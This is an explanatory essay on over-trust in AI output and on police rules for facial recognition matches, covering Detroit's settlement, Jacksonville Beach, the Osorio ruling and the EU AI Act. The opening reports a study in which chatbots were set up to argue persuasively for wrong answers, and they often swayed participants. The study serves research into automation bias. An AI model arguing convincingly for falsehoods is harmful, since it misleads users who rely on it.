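People may learn to reject a system's errors if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people were asked difficult questions with two possible answers and then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. The helpful chatbots consistently argued for the right answer and the unhelpful ones for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they accepted the advice of the helpful chatbots 67% of the time and that of the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unhelpful chatbots persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful ones.

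People given feedback learned which chatbot to distrust, but they remained poor at recognising which answers were wrong. Chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it only if participants had already been very confident in their own answer.

After software gives a hundred correct answers about clear pictures, users have good reason to trust it, but they may also trust it on blurred pictures, where it is unreliable. Employers could counter this by including degraded pictures in staff training and revealing the right answer after each decision. This would give staff a chance to learn which kinds of picture the software gets wrong.

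## Rules that require other evidence before anyone acts

Even with better displays and training, the person deciding whether to act may have only a poor image to go on. A rule can forbid that person to act until there is other evidence. Wrongful arrests have pushed some police departments, courts and legislators towards such rules for facial recognition searches, but the rules differ greatly in what they require of officers.

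### A match as a lead

Under the weakest kind of rule, a match is only a lead, and officers decide what else they need. Jacksonville Beach already had such a rule when its police sought Robert Dillon's arrest. According to the ACLU complaint, General Order 401.14 did not specify what other evidence officers needed, or require anyone to assess the picture, ask a supervisor or tell the judge about the limits of a face search. The order required an officer to make his own "identity determination", but he could think he had done so simply by comparing the two photographs.

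The ACLU of Maryland points out in a letter about police policy that warnings against arresting someone solely on a face recognition match have long been standard. In most of the known wrongful arrests, the police had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway. The warnings may still help, because cases where an officer reads one and drops a weak lead don't become public. But the condition is easy to meet, since a match and a line-up identification count as two pieces of evidence even if the second mostly repeats the first.

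A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet also limits agencies to algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has evaluated and that meet a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups. The policy leaves the percentage blank for each agency to fill in. Even a high percentage would be based on the institute's tests, so it would be a poor guide to the algorithm's accuracy on a dark photograph of a screen.

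### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit has much more specific rules, because Robert Williams sued the city over his arrest. In June 2024 the city agreed to change how its police use face searches and line-ups, and to pay him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the agreement and the new police directives. The court can enforce them for four years, during which the police may not weaken them.

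| Step | Jacksonville Beach | Detroit |
|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | No requirement | An examiner describes it and must refuse an unsuitable picture |
| Checking the match | The department makes its own decision | A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off |
| Photo line-up | No special rule after a face search | Only if other reliable evidence already points to the suspect |
| Arrest | Not solely on the search result | Needs reliable evidence beyond a match and a line-up |
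| Approval before an arrest | None required | Two commanding officers, in writing |
| Disclosure | None required | A report on the search goes with every warrant request |

The most important rule in the settlement requires a supervisor to confirm that there is an independent reason to suspect a person before any photo line-up takes place. Detroit's police chief, James White, had already compared the old practice to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup". He said in 2023 that it already violated department policy, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*.

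Other changes apply to the line-up itself. The suspect's photograph can't come from a face search. The officer presenting the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect, and the witness sees them one at a time without being told that police used facial recognition. These rules remove hints and make it harder to pick the closest likeness. But an innocent lookalike still looks like the culprit in a different photograph, so the rules could not replace the supervisor's check.

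The report on the search would have helped Williams too. It must show the probe image before and after any editing and list anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or the angle of the face. It must also state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database and when each was taken. Those details might have led a prosecutor to ask why the software had listed Williams's expired driving-licence photograph but not his current one. The form also has a space for the number of images the search produced, which was 486 in his case.

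In Detroit, warrant requests go to the county prosecutor, who must also receive the report in any case that leads to charges. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) notes that defence lawyers may then be able to obtain it. This differs substantially from cases like Kimberlee Williams's, in which, according to Yu and Wessler, the police concealed the face search from the court that issued the warrant. Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, proposes notice and disclosure before trial for such identifications, and expert witnesses to explain to juries how they go wrong.

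Detroit also limits searches to robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion. The theft police accused Williams of would not qualify, nor would the attempted luring in Dillon's case. Examiners first search a collection that includes mugshots, and they need a supervisor's approval before asking the state police to search the state's database. A smaller collection contains fewer lookalikes but is also less likely to contain the culprit.

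Two parts of the directive still depend heavily on judgment. It sets no minimum number of pixels or other test for an "unsuitable" picture, and the analyst in Williams's case went ahead despite recognising that the picture was poor. It also lists "eyewitness testimony" as an example of other evidence, but testimony that the suspect looks like the culprit may add very little, even outside a line-up. A witness who says that the culprit is a regular customer adds information that the software could not provide.

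### Nine searches in a year

Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* reports 28 searches in 2024, the year of the settlement. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer who represented Williams, told BridgeDetroit that the stricter policies were having their intended effect, although he would prefer no searches at all.

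There is less evidence about how well officers follow the rules when they do search. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for the week ending 4 January lists no searches in violation of policy. With nine searches a year, most weeks have no searches, so a report of no violations is reassuring only if the same result continues for a long time. The count also includes only violations that the department detects itself.

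The settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record the independent evidence for each one, and the department had to notify prosecutors if there was none. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete. The audit could show how often officers relied on a match and a line-up alone, including in cases that never became public.

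It would be tempting to judge the settlement by whether Detroit makes another wrongful arrest, but the numbers are too small. Three wrongful arrests after face searches in Detroit are publicly known, from 2019, 2020 and 2023. If the police ran about 100 searches in each of the five years from 2019 to 2023, that is three in 500, or 0.6%. At the same rate, nine searches a year would produce

$$9 \times 0.006 = 0.054$$

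known wrongful arrests a year, or about one every 18 years, even if the requirement for other evidence did nothing. The fall in searches has probably protected people, then, but it will be very hard to tell how much the evidence rule adds. A larger department with the same rule would provide a better test.

Indiana state law prohibits arrests based only on a match and a line-up. A statute stays in force when a settlement expires, and it covers departments that nobody has sued. But a prohibition works only if somebody can discover violations, so Detroit's reports and signatures may matter as much as the prohibition itself.

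### The Osorio ruling

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the US Constitution limits face searches. The case began when Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the check. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, accusing him of relying only on a face search.

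ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer argued that he had not violated clearly established law. Meredith denied him, at this stage, qualified immunity, which protects officials from having to pay damages unless the right they violated was already clear.

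Florence also had a policy that a match was only a lead, according to Osorio's complaint. Officers can be liable to the person they arrest for violating the Constitution, but not merely for breaking department policy. If other courts follow Meredith, officers will have a stronger reason to look for more evidence.

The case is still at an early stage, though. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

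Its central principle would not settle Dillon's case either, because the police there had a line-up as well as a match. Another part of the reasoning may help Dillon more. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Dillon similarly complains about what O'Connell left out.

An Ohio judge reached a related conclusion about a search warrant in a murder case. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, Judge Richard McMonagle compared the facial recognition match to information from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause by itself. The comparison is a good one, but a match can be even harder to check. An informant may say where the suspect works or what he did with the gun, which police can check. A match provides a name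 and a resemblance, so police have to find the other facts themselves. The case was still in dispute in April 2026, when NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, filed a brief about misleading warrant applications (NACDL, 2026).

### Two people and one picture

The European Union's AI Act relies more on human oversight. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include most remote biometric identification, such as searching for a suspect's face in a police database. It requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

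Article 14 bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A country can therefore drop the second check where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest.

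Article 26 of the Act also forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a search of recorded images. This rule resembles the Jacksonville Beach policy but has the force of law. The article doesn't specify what else police need, so a court would have to decide whether a line-up built around the match was enough.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as police face searches, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

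Detroit also requires a second examiner, and the value of that person depends on what she can see that the first could not. A piece of evidence changes the odds that a match is right by

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{match is right})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{match is wrong})}$$

In the earlier example of a bad probe image, one reviewer's agreement raised the chance that the match was right from 9% (odds of 9 to 91) to 22%. The effect of a second reviewer's agreement depends on how often she confirms right and wrong matches that the first has already confirmed. A lookalike who fooled one person will often fool another who is looking at the same blurry image. Suppose she confirms 90% of the right matches and 80% of the wrong ones. The table compares her with a second reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, and with phone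 records, which might place 90% of culprits near the crime but only 1% of innocent lookalikes from a statewide gallery.

| Evidence in addition to the match | Chance that the match is right |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| One reviewer agrees | 22% |
| Two reviewers agree and make mostly the same mistakes | 24% |
| Two reviewers agree and make unrelated mistakes | 45% |
| Phone records alone, no reviewer | 90% |

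The rates for the second reviewer and the phone records are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values. The phone records are strong evidence because where a man was that night is almost unrelated to how much his face resembles the culprit's. They would be weaker evidence if the police had searched a gallery of people from the same street.

A second reviewer can still catch a careless mistake, or refuse a picture that the first accepted. She is more useful if she records her decision without knowing the first reviewer's, and "separately" in Article 14 seems intended to achieve something like that. A disagreement between the two would be a good reason to stop. Their agreement should count for much less, and it should not replace evidence of another kind under either Detroit's rules or the Act. Detroit's officers need further evidence even after three people have signed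 the report.

### Medical software

Rules for medical devices focus more on the input. In 2021 regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published principles of good machine-learning practice, under which users should receive clear information about acceptable inputs and known limitations. For software that diagnoses disease from retinal photographs, US regulations also require clinical tests under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and a training programme on taking good pictures.

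These rules make it more likely that a nurse will recognise a bad photograph, but they don't require a second kind of evidence before a doctor acts. A general rule requiring one would make little sense, since a scan may be the only way to find a disease early. Police can make an arrest directly after a match, but in medicine the first action is usually a further test. A woman recalled after a mammogram, for example, has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy before anyone treats her for cancer.

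### Lost leads and delay

The main objection to requiring other evidence is that some criminals will go free. A surveillance picture may be all the police have, and some culprits leave no fingerprints, carry no phone and tell nobody what they did. How many go free depends on how often the police can find other evidence.

Suppose face searches with reasonably good pictures produce 100 suspects, 40 of them guilty. As in the earlier line-up example, a witness picks 80% of the guilty suspects and 60% of the innocent lookalikes. If the police arrest everyone the witness picks, they arrest 32 guilty people and 36 innocent ones. Now suppose they arrest only on other evidence, which they can find for 70% of the guilty and which wrongly incriminates 2% of the innocent. They then arrest 28 guilty people and about one innocent person, which is four fewer guilty people and about 35 fewer innocent ones.

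If the police could find other evidence for only half of the guilty, they would arrest 20 of them, and 12 would go free because of the rule. Some people would consider that too many when the crime is murder. The case for the rule is much stronger when the pictures are bad. If only nine of the 100 suspects were guilty, the police would arrest seven guilty people and 55 innocent ones after a line-up. Under the rule, if they could find other evidence for 70% of the guilty, they would arrest six guilty people and about two innocent ones.

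Detroit's limit on which crimes justify a face search has a different drawback, because it stops the police from getting a lead at all. Someone who tries to lure a child out of a restaurant is dangerous, and a face search might find him. A department that requires strong evidence before an arrest has less need to ban searches for whole categories of crime, although every extra search gives officers another chance to break the evidence rule. Victoria Camille, a member of Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners, told BridgeDetroit that the technology should be a last resort, according to Deadline Detroit. But if officers search only after other methods have failed, they will often have little left to check the result against.

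Delay is a weaker objection in most of these cases. O'Connell had Dillon's name for more than seven months before he asked for a warrant. A rule that limits only arrests also leaves officers free to call a suspect, ask where he was and request records. When there may be immediate danger, as with the gun alert at Kenwood, police can't wait for phone records. They need extra evidence they can get in seconds, for example by calling someone who can see the person or having a dispatcher check that nobody has cancelled the alert.
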